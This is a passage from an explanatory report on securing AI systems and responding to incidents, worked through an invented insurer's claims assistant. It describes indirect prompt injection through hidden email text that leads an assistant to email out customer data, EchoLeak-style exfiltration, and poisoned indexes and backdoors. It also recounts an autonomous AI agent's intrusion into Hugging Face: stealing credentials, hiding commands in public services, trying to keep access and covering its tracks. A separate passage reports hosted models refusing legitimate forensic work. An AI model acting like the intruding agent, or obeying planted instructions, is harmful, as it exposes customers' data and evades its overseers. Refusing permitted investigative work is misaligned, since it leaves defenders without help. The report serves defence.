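Many companies review new program code carefully but let a manager edit a system prompt in a settings page. Both can change what the system does. NIST (2026), in an outline of its planned controls for predictive AI, includes a recorded baseline configuration, an analysis of each change's effects, a separate test environment and limits on who can make changes. The insurer's clause could read:

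> Nobody may change a live system's model, settings, system prompt, tools, permissions, data sources or filters without the owner's approval. The author of a change may not approve it. The release record contains the exact versions, the test results and the steps to roll back the change. In an emergency, anyone on duty may turn off a tool or remove a permission without approval, but adding one still requires it.

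The last sentence treats removals and additions differently because a mistaken removal interrupts work, while a mistaken addition can expose customers' data. If the owner is also the author, the security team should approve the change.

The amount of testing should depend on the change. If correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt takes a week of manual tests, people will find ways around the rule. The insurer could run its fixed set of attacks automatically after every edit and keep manual tests for larger changes.

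Vendors also change systems without waiting for the customer's approval. When vendor A retires a model version, the insurer may have to accept the replacement before finishing its tests. The policy could require the application to turn off the email tool until the replacement passes. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that an industry coalition asked NIST to stress reassessment after updates, retraining and changes in how a system is used.

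### Logging and retention

NIST's essay on agents calls for detailed logs, including any approvals, but also for deletion rules and the removal of secrets. A single retention period cannot suit both investigators, who want a long history, and claimants, whose health details are in the logs.

The insurer could keep full traces for 90 days and a shorter action log for two years. The action log would contain the time, agent, employee, tool, claim number, any approval and the result, but no conversation text. If the insurer discovered a break-in 120 days after it began, the full traces from the first 30 days would be gone, but the action log would still show which claims the intruder had opened through the assistant. The agent should have no permission to edit the traces or the action log.

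The clause should give a deletion deadline for every copy of the data, including test data and embeddings. The evaluation dataset in the insurer's data-flow record has no deadline. The policy also needs to name someone who can suspend deletion when an investigation starts.

### Suppliers and exceptions

The supplier clause can simply bar vendors from receiving company data until the owner has updated the data-flow record and the security team has approved the contract terms. It should apply the same rule to a new AI feature in an existing product, because staff may otherwise assume the old approval covers it.

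Exceptions often outlast their reasons. A developer gets permission to use a shared account for a two-week trial, the trial becomes the real service and nobody returns to the account. The insurer's clause could read:

> An exception lists the rule, the system, the reason, the temporary safeguards and the manager who accepts the risk. It expires after at most 90 days unless that manager renews it in writing. System owners may not approve exceptions for their own systems.

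The security team should also count exceptions to each rule. If six teams need the same exception, the rule may be impractical and the company should consider changing it.

### Retiring a system

Switching off the user interface leaves most of a system in place. The keys still work, the index still contains claim files and the vendors still have their copies. When the invented insurer replaces its assistant and classifier, it should work in this order:

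1. Stop the indexing and mail-sorting programs so that no new data enters.
2. Copy any records that the law or an open investigation requires.
3. Revoke API keys A and C, the upload key, the mail token, the deployment account and the service accounts. Keep one administrator's sign-in at each vendor.
4. Delete the index, its embeddings, the evaluation dataset and their backups.
5. Delete the classifier's weights from the training server, vendor C and engineers' computers. A fine-tuned model can reveal something about the emails that shaped it.
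6. Ask vendors A, B and C to delete their copies, including those held by subcontractors, and obtain written confirmation.
7. Close the vendor accounts, then try every old key and confirm that it fails.

The insurer has to keep an administrator's sign-in active until the sixth step because it may need that sign-in to export or delete data. Before the third step, the insurer should check whether another program uses any of the same credentials. Engineers can use the recorded hash of the classifier's weights to find exact copies under other file names.

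Retiring a system can take months. If vendor B cannot delete traces early, the last trace will expire 90 days after the last request, and backups may last longer. The policy should keep the owner responsible, and the inventory entry open, until every deletion is complete. If a vendor will not confirm deletion, the owner should record which data the vendor may still hold instead of marking the system as retired.

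### What the frameworks require

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Binding? | Certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Voluntary | No |
| NIST SP 800-53 overlays | Outline, January 2026 | Voluntary for private companies | No |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Current edition 2022 | Voluntary | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published 2023 | Voluntary | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Published October 2026 | Voluntary guidance | No |
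| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published December 2025 | Voluntary | The standard does not create one |
| UK code of practice | Published January 2025 | Voluntary | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | In the Act; duties start later | Law for high-risk systems | Separate legal conformity assessment |

*The main frameworks and their status. A contract can make a voluntary standard compulsory for the companies that sign it.*

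The Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Megas and colleagues divide it into three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The first is the most relevant to the clauses above. NIST planned to publish a fuller "initial public draft" in 2026. Its page for *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026) still listed the Profile as a draft in August, and there was no sign of a newer version by early December.

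The SP 800-53 overlays, which adapt NIST's control catalogue to AI, will be more detailed. NIST plans an overview and four volumes, on predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and agents. The overlays are written for organisations that already have security policies and the catalogue's controls for "moderate impact" systems, so they are a poor starting point for a company that has neither.

NIST intended to issue the first two drafts by the third quarter of US fiscal year 2026 (April to June 2026). On 20 October, its project page still offered the January outline, under the project's new name, "Super Intelligence". Older documents keep their old titles, so a policy that cites them should use the document numbers. The whole series is due to be finished in 2027 if resources permit.

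The overlays are based on a NIST list of attacks on machine learning. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a new draft under the same title that includes an index of attacks on agents. Comments are open until 18 December, so the list may change before the overlays are finished.

ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 are the two standards in the table with established certification. For each, an outside auditor checks whether the company has a working process for finding risks, assigning responsibilities, reviewing results and correcting failures. As with a SOC 2 report, the scope of either certificate may leave out the AI system, and neither certificate shows that an assistant resists prompt injection.

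ISO/IEC published its 27090 guidance on 14 October 2026. According to the abstract in ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, it describes threats such as data poisoning and model theft, their consequences and possible measures against them. Because it gives guidance rather than requirements, a company can use it to improve its risk assessment but cannot be certified against it.

ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes EN 304 223 as minimum requirements for everyone in the AI supply chain. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard grew out of the UK government's code of practice and earlier guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies. The overlap between the code and the standard is therefore weak evidence that two groups independently reached the same conclusions. It does save work, since a company that meets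 the standard should have covered most of the code. An earlier ETSI specification split the 13 principles into 72 items that a company can track, according to UKAuthority.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the only legal duty in the table, and it falls mainly on the provider. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, they must also have protections against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

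The Act's rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postpone this to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. EVS (2025), the Estonian standards body, lists no EU directive or regulation that ETSI's standard supports, so following the standard does not automatically mean complying with the Act.

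The insurer's assistant is probably not high-risk, because the Act's insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, not claims handling. If a manager later used the assistant to price health policies, the insurer would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. The clause on new uses should therefore require a legal check as well as a security check.

### Practitioners' criticisms and NIST's replies

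NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the Profile. Its formal report on the January workshop lists governance and the Profile's stability over time among the main themes. Participants worried that very specific guidance would soon be out of date, but they also asked for examples and practical help, especially for smaller organisations. NIST is therefore keeping the Profile general and putting details in the overlays. This is sensible, but smaller organisations will have only the general guidance until the overlays appear.

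The draft Profile gave every outcome a priority from 1 to 3, and many readers found the system unclear. In its *Discussion Essay* (2026) on the Profile's contents, NIST prefers to remove the priorities, arguing that they would become outdated quickly, conflict with other profiles and suit some industries badly. These are good reasons, but a company with two security staff would lose advice on where to start.

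Some readers also complained about overlap. They feared that companies or regulators would treat the draft's frequent phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" as a second set of requirements alongside their own. Others thought that the phrase hid real differences, such as prompt attacks and the theft of model weights. NIST prefers to replace it with a statement that it has found no AI-specific considerations. It set aside a longer version that reminded organisations to protect AI components, their connections and the channels through which they act. The insurer should include that reminder in its own policy, because an existing rule on email security, for example, may not mention email written by a model.

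### Turning one outcome into a rule

A framework outcome describes a result, but the company still has to decide who does what. Under outcome PR.AA-01 of the Cybersecurity Framework, an organisation manages the identities and credentials of its authorised users, services and hardware. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) adds that AI systems should have unique and traceable identities.

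| Part | At the invented insurer |
|---|---|
| Rule | Every program in the claims assistant has its own account, and every tool call records both that account and the employee who made the request |
| Owner | Head of claims IT |
| Evidence | A monthly list of accounts and the programs that use them, plus 20 randomly chosen tool calls that the security team has matched to the database or mail log and to an employee |
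| Failure | Any shared account, or any call that the team cannot match |

*One framework outcome as a rule that the insurer can check.*

The insurer would fail its first check because its data-flow record shows that the indexing program and the claims application share the index service account. If someone planted a false passage in the index, the insurer could not tell from the log which program had written it. The insurer should give the indexing program an account that can write to the index and the claims application one that can only read it. An attacker who took over the application's account could not then use it to plant documents.

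## How are AI security incidents detected and investigated?

An AI security incident is an event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or of anything it can access. A wrong answer alone does not meet that definition. If the invented insurer's assistant reports €480 instead of €840 because it misread an invoice, that is a quality problem, but it is an integrity breach if the error came from a false document that somebody planted in the index. The handler sees the same answer in both cases, so only the records can show the cause.

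### Two definitions of an incident

CoSAI's summary sorts AI incidents into performance failures, security vulnerabilities, bias and misuse, so a model that slowly becomes less accurate counts as an incident even if nobody attacked it. For AI security incidents, CoSAI has a narrower list of five domains: data, models, deployment, infrastructure and user interaction.

Japan's AI Safety Institute, in its *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), distinguishes an "incident" from an "AI incident". It takes its definition of "incident" from a 2014 US law. That definition covers unauthorised threats to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and violations of law or security policy. In an "AI incident", a system's behaviour unexpectedly departs from ethical norms or safety standards by more than society or the organisation will tolerate.

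| Event at the invented insurer | Incident? | AI incident? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant misreads one invoice | No | Only if the harm exceeds what the insurer tolerates |
| The classifier sends most claims from one ethnic group to the fraud queue | Only if this breaks a law or policy | Yes |
| A thief uses API key A | Yes | No, because the model behaves normally |
| Hidden instructions make the assistant email a claim file to a stranger | Yes | Yes |

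*How the Japanese institute's two definitions would apply to four invented events.*

A team would miss the stolen key if it responded only to "AI incidents", or the biased classifier if it looked only for attackers. The institute also points out that people often recognise an AI incident only after ordinary monitoring raises an alarm and later analysis suggests that the AI was the cause. The insurer should therefore have staff report both strange answers and suspicious emails to the same team, which can classify them later.

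### The incident cycle

NIST's guide to incident response is SP 800-61 Rev. 3. CoSAI applies its cycle to AI systems.

| Part of the cycle | At the invented insurer |
|---|---|
| Govern | Decide who may declare an incident and who may release a new classifier |
| Identify | List the models, prompts, datasets and vendors |
| Protect | Limit what the assistant's accounts can open |
| Detect | Collect traces and watch for unusual queries and emails |
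| Respond | Investigate, stop the harm and tell the people affected |
| Recover | Restore a trusted version and test it before use |
| Improve | Add the attack to the test set and correct the procedures |

*The NIST cycle, with invented examples.*

The Japanese institute describes the same guide as having four stages: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Those stages come from the guide's previous revision, and many teams still use them. The work is much the same under either scheme.

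In CoSAI's sample division of roles, an incident commander is accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline, after consulting the lawyers. That consultation could delay the response while data is leaving. The invented insurer's policy is faster because it lets anyone on duty suspend the assistant, and the commander can reverse that decision later.

### What an investigator needs from a trace

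Most of the records below come from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's published list of what to log for systems built on language models.

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Time, in one time zone for all systems | In what order did things happen? |
| User, role, sign-in method, device and network address | Who asked, and was it really that person? |
| A session number that every log shares | Which queries and emails belong to this conversation? |
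| Prompt, and version of the system prompt | What did the user ask, and which rules applied? |
| Retrieved passages, their sources and any refused access | What outside text reached the model? |
| Raw output | What exactly did the model produce? |
| Tool calls, with parameters, approvals, results and the amount of data returned | What did the system do, and who allowed it? |
| Where the output went | Could a browser or another program have acted on it? |
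| Model version, settings and filters | Was this the system that the team had tested? |
| Changes to permissions, connectors and keys | What was different from last week? |

*Records for investigating an incident.*

When a RAG system gives a harmful answer, the retrieved passages are the most important evidence. The Japanese institute notes that an investigator who can see only the question and the answer cannot tell whether the cause was poisoned data, a faulty outside service or an error by the model itself. The trace should contain each passage as the model received it, not just the document's name, because the attacker may have edited or deleted the document since.

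An investigator needs the raw output because a rerun may not reproduce it. Suppose an instruction hidden in an email works 2% of the time. If the investigator resends the same context 50 times, there is a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that every run will look harmless, so harmless reruns don't prove that the email is safe. Reruns can still test whether the email caused the incident if the investigator makes several hundred in an isolated copy of the system, half with the email and half without, and compares how often the harmful behavior occurs.

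"Raw" means the text before the application formats it or removes anything. In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the stolen data was in the web address of an image. A screenshot of the answer would not have shown that address.

### How much text to keep

Full traces help investigators, but they also collect customers' private details in one place. The attacker who copied Cursor's traces then used the credentials inside them. As a compromise for sensitive prompts, the Isle of Man centre suggests storing either a hash of the prompt with the time, user and model, or the text with personal details and secrets masked.

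Investigators can use a hash to confirm that a prompt was identical to a text they already have, but not to find an unknown attack or a slightly reworded copy of a known one. Hashes also may not protect privacy well. Someone who steals them can hash every possible policy number and look for matches, unless the insurer mixes a secret key into the calculation.

Masked text is more useful if the same customer always gets the same placeholder. An investigator can then see that a session about customer 17 also opened the records of customers 18 and 19, without learning their names. A separate, restricted table would link the placeholders to real people when the insurer has to contact them. However, masking software looks for familiar patterns, so it will miss a secret that an attacker has encoded.

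After the Hugging Face intrusion, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, told companies to confirm that they fully record the activity of high-risk agents. That is right for tool calls, which show what an agent did, but the case for keeping every conversation is weaker. The invented insurer's plan to delete full traces long before the action log is a reasonable compromise. The insurer could also encrypt the full traces, require two people to open them and log each access.

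### Observability and controllability

The Japanese institute proposes two tests of whether an organisation is ready for an AI incident. Observability is how far the organisation can monitor the system's data flows, internal state and basis for decisions in real time. Controllability is how far it can limit the effects of the system's behaviour as the situation requires, and combining the two tests gives four quadrants.

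| | Can control | Cannot control |
|---|---|---|
| **Can observe** | Ideal: staff see that one email is causing the trouble and block only that email | Limited control: staff watch the assistant send emails but have no way to stop it |
| **Cannot observe** | Limited observation: staff can't find the cause, so they shut down the whole assistant | Unmanaged: staff learn about the emails from an angry customer and can do nothing |

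*The institute's four quadrants, with examples from the invented insurer.*

A company with a working off switch may think it is prepared and overlook the lower left quadrant. In one of the institute's hypothetical cases, an attacker plants an instruction in an FAQ, and a call-centre assistant starts telling everyone that returns are free. Neither the model's developer nor the company that fine-tuned it finds a fault on its side. The business using the assistant can't find the cause either, so it suspends its use of AI.

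The institute sets no thresholds, so two assessors could put the same system in different quadrants. A customer of a hosted model also cannot have full observability, because vendor A can hide the model's reasoning and internal state. The insurer can make the tests concrete by setting itself timed tasks, such as ten minutes to find every session that retrieved a given email and two minutes to turn off one tool.

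The institute envisions a future "AI as an Incident Judge" that would infer the cause of an incident and choose the smallest effective response. Its examples are hypothetical. A real intrusion in July 2026 showed how useful AI can be in an investigation and how it can fail.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, processes uploaded datasets with programs called workers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that a malicious dataset exploited two flaws in this processing to run code on a worker. The intruder then took control of the underlying machine, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters (groups of machines that run programs together). An autonomous AI agent system carried out the whole attack. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the activity to its own models, which it had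 been evaluating.

Hugging Face published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, investigators recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters.

| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Building a channel for commands |
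| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Taking over clusters |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, trying to keep access and cleaning up |

*The intruder's actions by day, as noze reports them. Some of the first day's actions took place before the intruder reached Hugging Face.*

Much of the damage resulted from ordinary mistakes. A set-up error had given a shared account administrator rights over several clusters, and on Saturday evening the intruder used a stolen credential for that account. A compromised machine could also access a valid key for the company's private network. The intruder sent commands through well-known public services, including text-sharing sites and datasets on Hugging Face itself, so an alarm for disreputable web addresses would not have detected them.

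The two Hugging Face accounts differ on how well detection worked. The July 16 disclosure says that a language model that sorts security alerts revealed the compromise by connecting several signals. According to noze's summary, the later report acknowledges that several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody combined them or raised their priority in time. Both accounts can be true if the model connected the signals late. About two thirds of the actions in the attack took place at the weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

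SANS, a security training organisation, published a commentary by a co-author of the Cloud Security Alliance's review of the incident. According to the commentary, the early probes were individually too weak to trigger an escalation. Combining weak signals can solve this problem. Suppose three kinds of minor alert each appear on a given server on 5% of days. If they are independent, all three will appear on the same day about once in 8,000 days. A company with 1,000 servers would see this happen on one of them about every eight days, which is rare enough to investigate each time.

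Because reading the attacker's 17,600 actions by hand was impractical, Hugging Face had AI agents go through the log to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of days. The agents also helped decode the attacker's messages. A simple search of the logs had found only a quarter as many stolen secrets as the team found after decoding, so replacing only those secrets would have left most of the stolen ones working.

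Much of the log was also misleading. Most of the actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira said the agent had made every destructive call to the cloud service in a mode that only simulates the action. An investigator who counted commands without checking their results would have greatly overstated the damage. SANS adds that leftover test code looked just like real malware, which led the team to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure.

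Elastic, which sells security monitoring, lists signs that an intruder is an AI agent. An agent may repeat an action that has already succeeded, or follow a skilled exploit with a malformed command. Elastic recommends using these signs as context for other alerts, since a careless human or a faulty script could leave similar traces.

Elastic reports that the only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets of solutions to security tests. According to noze, the intruder could also change source code, but a review found no unauthorised changes, and network records ruled out bulk copying of an internal database. These findings come from the victim's own investigation, and no independent forensic team had confirmed them when noze wrote its summary.

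### Why hosted models refused to help

Hugging Face first sent the attack data to commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models refused much of the work because the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. Reconstructing an attack involves giving a model real malicious commands and asking what those commands do, and an attacker might ask the same thing.

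The Hugging Face team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside Hugging Face. The company advises others to choose and test such a model before an incident, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

Some providers give approved security teams fewer restrictions, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme after the incident. SANS argues that an exception process does not replace a tested model. A company could have both, since approval is of little use if the provider is down or the evidence is too sensitive to send out. A small insurer may not own hardware that can run a large model, but it could ask its outside forensic firm which model the firm uses, where it runs and whether anyone has tried it on real malicious code.

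### How well can AI agents investigate?

In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on investigations of ten compromised cloud machines. The researchers, mostly from Alibaba, attacked each machine over a real network and saved a copy of its disk. An agent received the copy along with alerts, a list of software flaws and the results of configuration checks. It had to explain the intrusion and write a plan for repairing the machine. Only 30–40% of the attackers' actions were of a kind that triggers alerts, so the agent had to find the rest by searching the disk.

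Security experts wrote 280 checkpoints for the ten machines. Each checkpoint was worth up to three points for detection (finding the problem, supporting it with evidence and identifying its cause) and up to two for a correct and complete repair plan. No model achieved complete detection and remediation on any machine. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average scores, 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for repair planning. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% and 36.0%.

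All 23 models were better at detecting incidents than at planning the response. Their plans typically included the obvious first step, such as deleting a malicious file, but left out replacing leaked passwords or checking that the business service still worked. The models were also weak at finding the mechanisms that let an attacker return after a restart, with an average detection score of 58.8%, though a conventional scanner scored only 2.1%.

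Opus 4.7's averages cover only nine machines because it refused every attempt at the tenth, which involved a self-spreading malicious package. The refusals at Hugging Face were therefore not unique. The scores are also limited because three of the tested models served as the judges, and Alibaba makes the Qwen models that took part. Newer models may score higher, but human investigators should still find it useful to examine the traces that triggered no alert, because an agent's report can look complete without them.

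### The first hour at the invented insurer

Suppose an update on Monday evening accidentally turned off the checks on the assistant's outgoing email. At 9:10 on Tuesday, an alert reports that the assistant has sent claim data to an address that isn't in the customer database.

Between 9:10 and 9:15, the analyst on duty checks the mail server's log to confirm that the message was sent, since the model might have requested the send without the message going out. The analyst then turns off the email tool, which takes seconds and destroys no evidence, and starts a written record of every step.

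**9:15–9:25.** The analyst suspends automatic deletion at vendor B and in the mailbox, exports the trace and the mail and database logs, and records a hash of each file to show later that nobody has altered it. Asking the assistant why it sent the email would not help, because the model would generate a new, plausible explanation rather than retrieve a record of what happened.

**9:25–9:35.** To find the cause, the analyst looks for the first place where the outside address appears.

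| What the records show | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The mail log has the message, but no trace has a matching tool call | Someone used the mail token outside the application |
| The address is in the handler's question | A handler's mistake, or a dishonest insider |
| The address first appears in a retrieved passage | Indirect prompt injection |
| The address first appears in the model's output | The model invented it, or an earlier text contained it in encoded form |

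*Four explanations for the same outgoing email.*

In this case, the address is in hidden text in an email that arrived on Friday. The text contained instructions for the model to look up two other customers and send out their details, and both queries appear in the database log.

**9:35–9:50.** The analyst searches for every session that retrieved the same passage and finds six. The model ignored the hidden text in three of them. In another, on Monday afternoon, it tried to send an email, but the application blocked the request and raised an alert that nobody read. The email went out in the other two, both on Tuesday morning. The second email contained the details of three more customers, so the insurer now knows of five affected people. The analyst also checks all of the assistant's outgoing mail since the update, because another attacker may have used different wording. An AI model could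 speed up these searches, but it should have no tools because it would read the same hidden instructions.

**9:50–10:00.** The change record shows that Monday's update turned off the email checks. The analyst uses the Isle of Man centre's questions to rate the severity. The serious concern is confidentiality, because the emails contained health details. Integrity and availability are lesser concerns, because the assistant's database account cannot change records and the service is still running apart from its email tool.

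By ten o'clock the incident commander should have a one-page note that separates facts from guesses. The insurer knows which two emails left, whose data they contained and which update let them through. It believes that the sender of Friday's email planned the theft, although that person's account may have been hacked. It does not know whether anyone has read the stolen data, or whether the index contains other emails with instructions that have not yet been retrieved.

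## How are AI security incidents contained, and how are systems restored?

Containment means stopping an incident from spreading or doing more damage. By ten o'clock on Tuesday, the fictional insurer has turned off its assistant's email tool, but the malicious email is still in the index and can reach the model. Eradication removes the cause, in this case the email and the update that switched off the outgoing checks. Recovery returns the system to normal operation.

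### The order of containment

The team should deal first with whatever could do the most damage in the next few minutes. For an agent, that usually gives this order:

1. Capture evidence that a shutdown would erase, such as a program's working memory and temporary files, but only if the delay is safe.
2. Revoke credentials. A thief can use a stolen key from any computer, so changes to the insurer's own network may not stop it.
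3. Block outbound traffic. One network rule can stop every program on a machine from sending data out, including any the attacker has installed.
4. Disable tools and freeze queues, because an email that the agent wrote a minute ago may still be waiting to go out.
5. Isolate memory and data sources so that the model doesn't read the same instructions again.
6. Decide whether to stop the model.

The team stops the model last because without credentials, network access or tools it can only produce text. If the text itself is dangerous, for example because handlers are paying out wrong amounts based on it, the team should stop the model much sooner.

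Published advice differs on when to collect evidence. CoSAI recommends making forensic copies, including of the vector database and the model's weights, before containment. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list revoking credentials, blocking traffic and freezing queues before taking snapshots. Containing the incident first is safer during a leak, because copying a large index takes time and the index will still be there after the attacker loses access. On Tuesday the analyst could turn off the email tool immediately because the traces and mail log were already on disk.

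Some teams leave an attacker active in an isolated environment to learn more. The attacker may use the delay to reach other systems, so NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) recommends that teams consult their lawyers first. NIST also suggests considering how long each containment measure will last, for example a few hours, two weeks or permanently. If the hypothetical insurer sets no time limit for turning off its email tool, a colleague may turn it back on before anyone has repaired the checks.

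An AI agent's off switch must work even when the agent is malfunctioning. Japan's AI Safety Institute recommends a separate control interface with higher privileges, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that a shutdown should not depend on completing a risky action. The insurer should therefore suspend the assistant's account at the sign-in service instead of typing "stop" into the chat.

### Different systems need different steps

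| System | Main containment steps | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | Block the attacker's account; filter inputs and outputs; lower the temperature | A lower temperature doesn't help if the harmful answer is also the most likely one |
| System with memory | Isolate the affected sessions; copy the memory, then reset it | A full reset also deletes useful notes |
| Retrieval system | Quarantine the suspect source; check retrieved passages | Copies may exist under other names |
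| Agent | Disable tools; tighten authorisation and permissions | Completed actions stay done |

*Containment by type of system, based on CoSAI's framework.*

The hypothetical insurer's assistant uses both retrieval and tools, so it needs the steps in the last two rows. It saves nothing between conversations, but the analyst should close any open conversation that contains the malicious passage.

The AI Safety Institute argues for isolating as little of the system as possible, because shutting it all down interrupts unaffected work. In its hypothetical case of a call-centre assistant with a poisoned FAQ, the better-prepared company switches to a backup FAQ and keeps answering customers. This approach works only if the team knows the cause. On Tuesday the insurer can quarantine one email and leave the assistant available for questions. If no trace had contained the outside address, the insurer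 would have to suspend much more.

### Who may order a shutdown

Anyone on duty at the hypothetical insurer can stop the assistant, whereas CoSAI's scheme has staff wait for the incident commander. Restarting the assistant requires more authority, because a mistaken restart can expose customers' data.

| Action at the invented insurer | Who may order it | Who may reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off one tool or quarantine one document | Anyone on duty | System owner, after a test |
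| Suspend the whole assistant | Anyone on duty | Incident commander and system owner |
| Cut off a vendor | Security analyst or incident commander | System owner and security team |

*Authority to stop and restart parts of the system.*

Software can also contain an incident without waiting for a person. Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest that when an agent behaves abnormally, the system should reduce the agent's autonomy by pausing its tools, simulating its actions or requiring approval for each one. An attacker could trigger such a rule to interrupt the service, so automatic measures should be narrow and staff should be able to override them.

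### Why replacing the model may not end the incident

If vendor A gave the insurer a different model on Tuesday, the application would send it the same malicious email. A new model also wouldn't remove an attack from the other places where Dehghantanha and Homayoun say it can persist, including memory, an agent's working files, access tokens and the channel that delivers software updates.

| Component | What may survive a change of model | Known-good version to keep |
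|---|---|---|
| System prompt | An added instruction | Approved text, with its hash |
| Memory | A false note | A dated copy from before the attack |
| Index | A planted passage | A clean snapshot, or vetted sources and the indexing program |
| Adapter (a small set of extra weights added to a base model) | A backdoor | The tested file, its hash and its training data |
| Tool settings | A wider permission or a changed address | The approved list of tools, descriptions and permissions |

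*Components to check after an incident. The invented assistant has no saved memory or adapter.*

A "known-good" version is one that somebody has tested and has reason to believe predates the attack. NIST advises checking backups for signs of compromise and file corruption before using them. The restored components also have to work together. An index built with one embedding model is generally useless with another, and an old system prompt may refer to a tool that no longer exists. The hypothetical insurer should save and test these components as a set, and store their hashes where the application cannot change them.

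### Rollback, rebuilding and retraining

| Method | Main costs | What may remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back to an earlier copy | Often minutes of work; loss of later data and improvements | Whether the copy predates the attack |
| Rebuild an index from its sources | Computing time; checking the sources | Whether the sources contain other planted documents |
| Retrain a model | Computing time; checking examples; a full round of tests | Whether poisoned examples remain, and whether the base model was clean |

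*Three ways to repair a poisoned system.*

CoSAI recommends all three methods but gives no cost estimates. For a small model, staff time may cost far more than computing. Suppose the invented insurer finds that someone has poisoned its email classifier, which it trained on 60,000 emails. If a person needs 20 seconds to check each label, checking them all would take about 333 hours, or 42 eight-hour days. Checking only the emails from suspicious senders would be much quicker, but could miss an attacker who used many addresses.

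Rolling back to an older classifier avoids most of this work. If the first poisoned email arrived in March, it cannot have affected weights saved in February. That timing is stronger evidence that the classifier is clean than good test results, which a backdoored model can also produce. However, the February classifier won't recognise newer kinds of fraud, and it may be poisoned too if the investigator has the wrong date for the first poisoned email.

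Proving that retraining has removed a backdoor is harder. Investigators who know the trigger can test several hundred emails with and without it and compare the results, but if they don't know it, no practical test can cover every possible phrase. Further training on clean data is also weak protection, since Souly and colleagues found that it weakened a backdoor only slowly. The insurer should instead retrain from the base model, or from a different one if it suspects the base model itself, leave out every suspect example and keep the new classifier's decisions under review.

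Malicious content can also re-enter a system after a successful repair. The insurer trains its classifier on incoming emails and copies some traces into its evaluation dataset, so it should mark the malicious email as excluded from both the training data and the evaluation dataset.

### How long the system can be down and how much data it can lose

NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* defines three measures for planning recovery:

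- Maximum tolerable downtime is the longest interruption to a business process that its owner will accept.
- The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest that a system can be unavailable before the effect on other systems and on the business becomes unacceptable.
- The recovery point objective (RPO) is the point in time before the disruption to which the organisation must be able to restore its data.

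The RTO is normally shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime, because staff need time to catch up after the system returns. If the insurer's handlers can work without the assistant for eight hours before payments fall seriously behind, and catching up takes two hours, the RTO is at most six hours. An RPO of 24 hours means the insurer accepts losing up to a day of index updates, so it needs a snapshot at least once a day.

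A shorter RTO usually costs more, since it may require a second system that is always running. NIST advises comparing the cost of recovery with the cost of downtime, which grows as the interruption continues. The six-hour target would not justify a complete duplicate of the assistant if staff can search the claim files themselves.

Daily snapshots meet the recovery point objective (RPO) after a disk failure but may not after poisoning, because the newest snapshots can be poisoned too.

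### When every snapshot is poisoned

In a separate invented case, the insurer discovers a poisoned document that entered the index nine days ago. The insurer keeps daily snapshots for seven days, so the last clean one expired at least two days ago and all the remaining ones contain the document.

If investigators are sure that this is the only bad document, they can delete its passages from the current index in minutes. They can't be sure here, because the indexing program and the claims application still share an account, so an attacker who controlled the application could have added others unnoticed. The insurer therefore decides to rebuild the index from its claim files and emails. The computing time is:

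2,000,000 passages ÷ 500 passages per second = 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes

The insurer must vet the sources first, or the rebuild will copy poisoned content into the new index. Suppose 2,000 emails arrive each day, or 18,000 in nine days. A search for hidden text, suspicious instructions and false company guidance flags 1% of them, or 180. One person spending two minutes on each needs six hours to review them. The review and rebuild together take just over seven hours, which exceeds the six-hour RTO.

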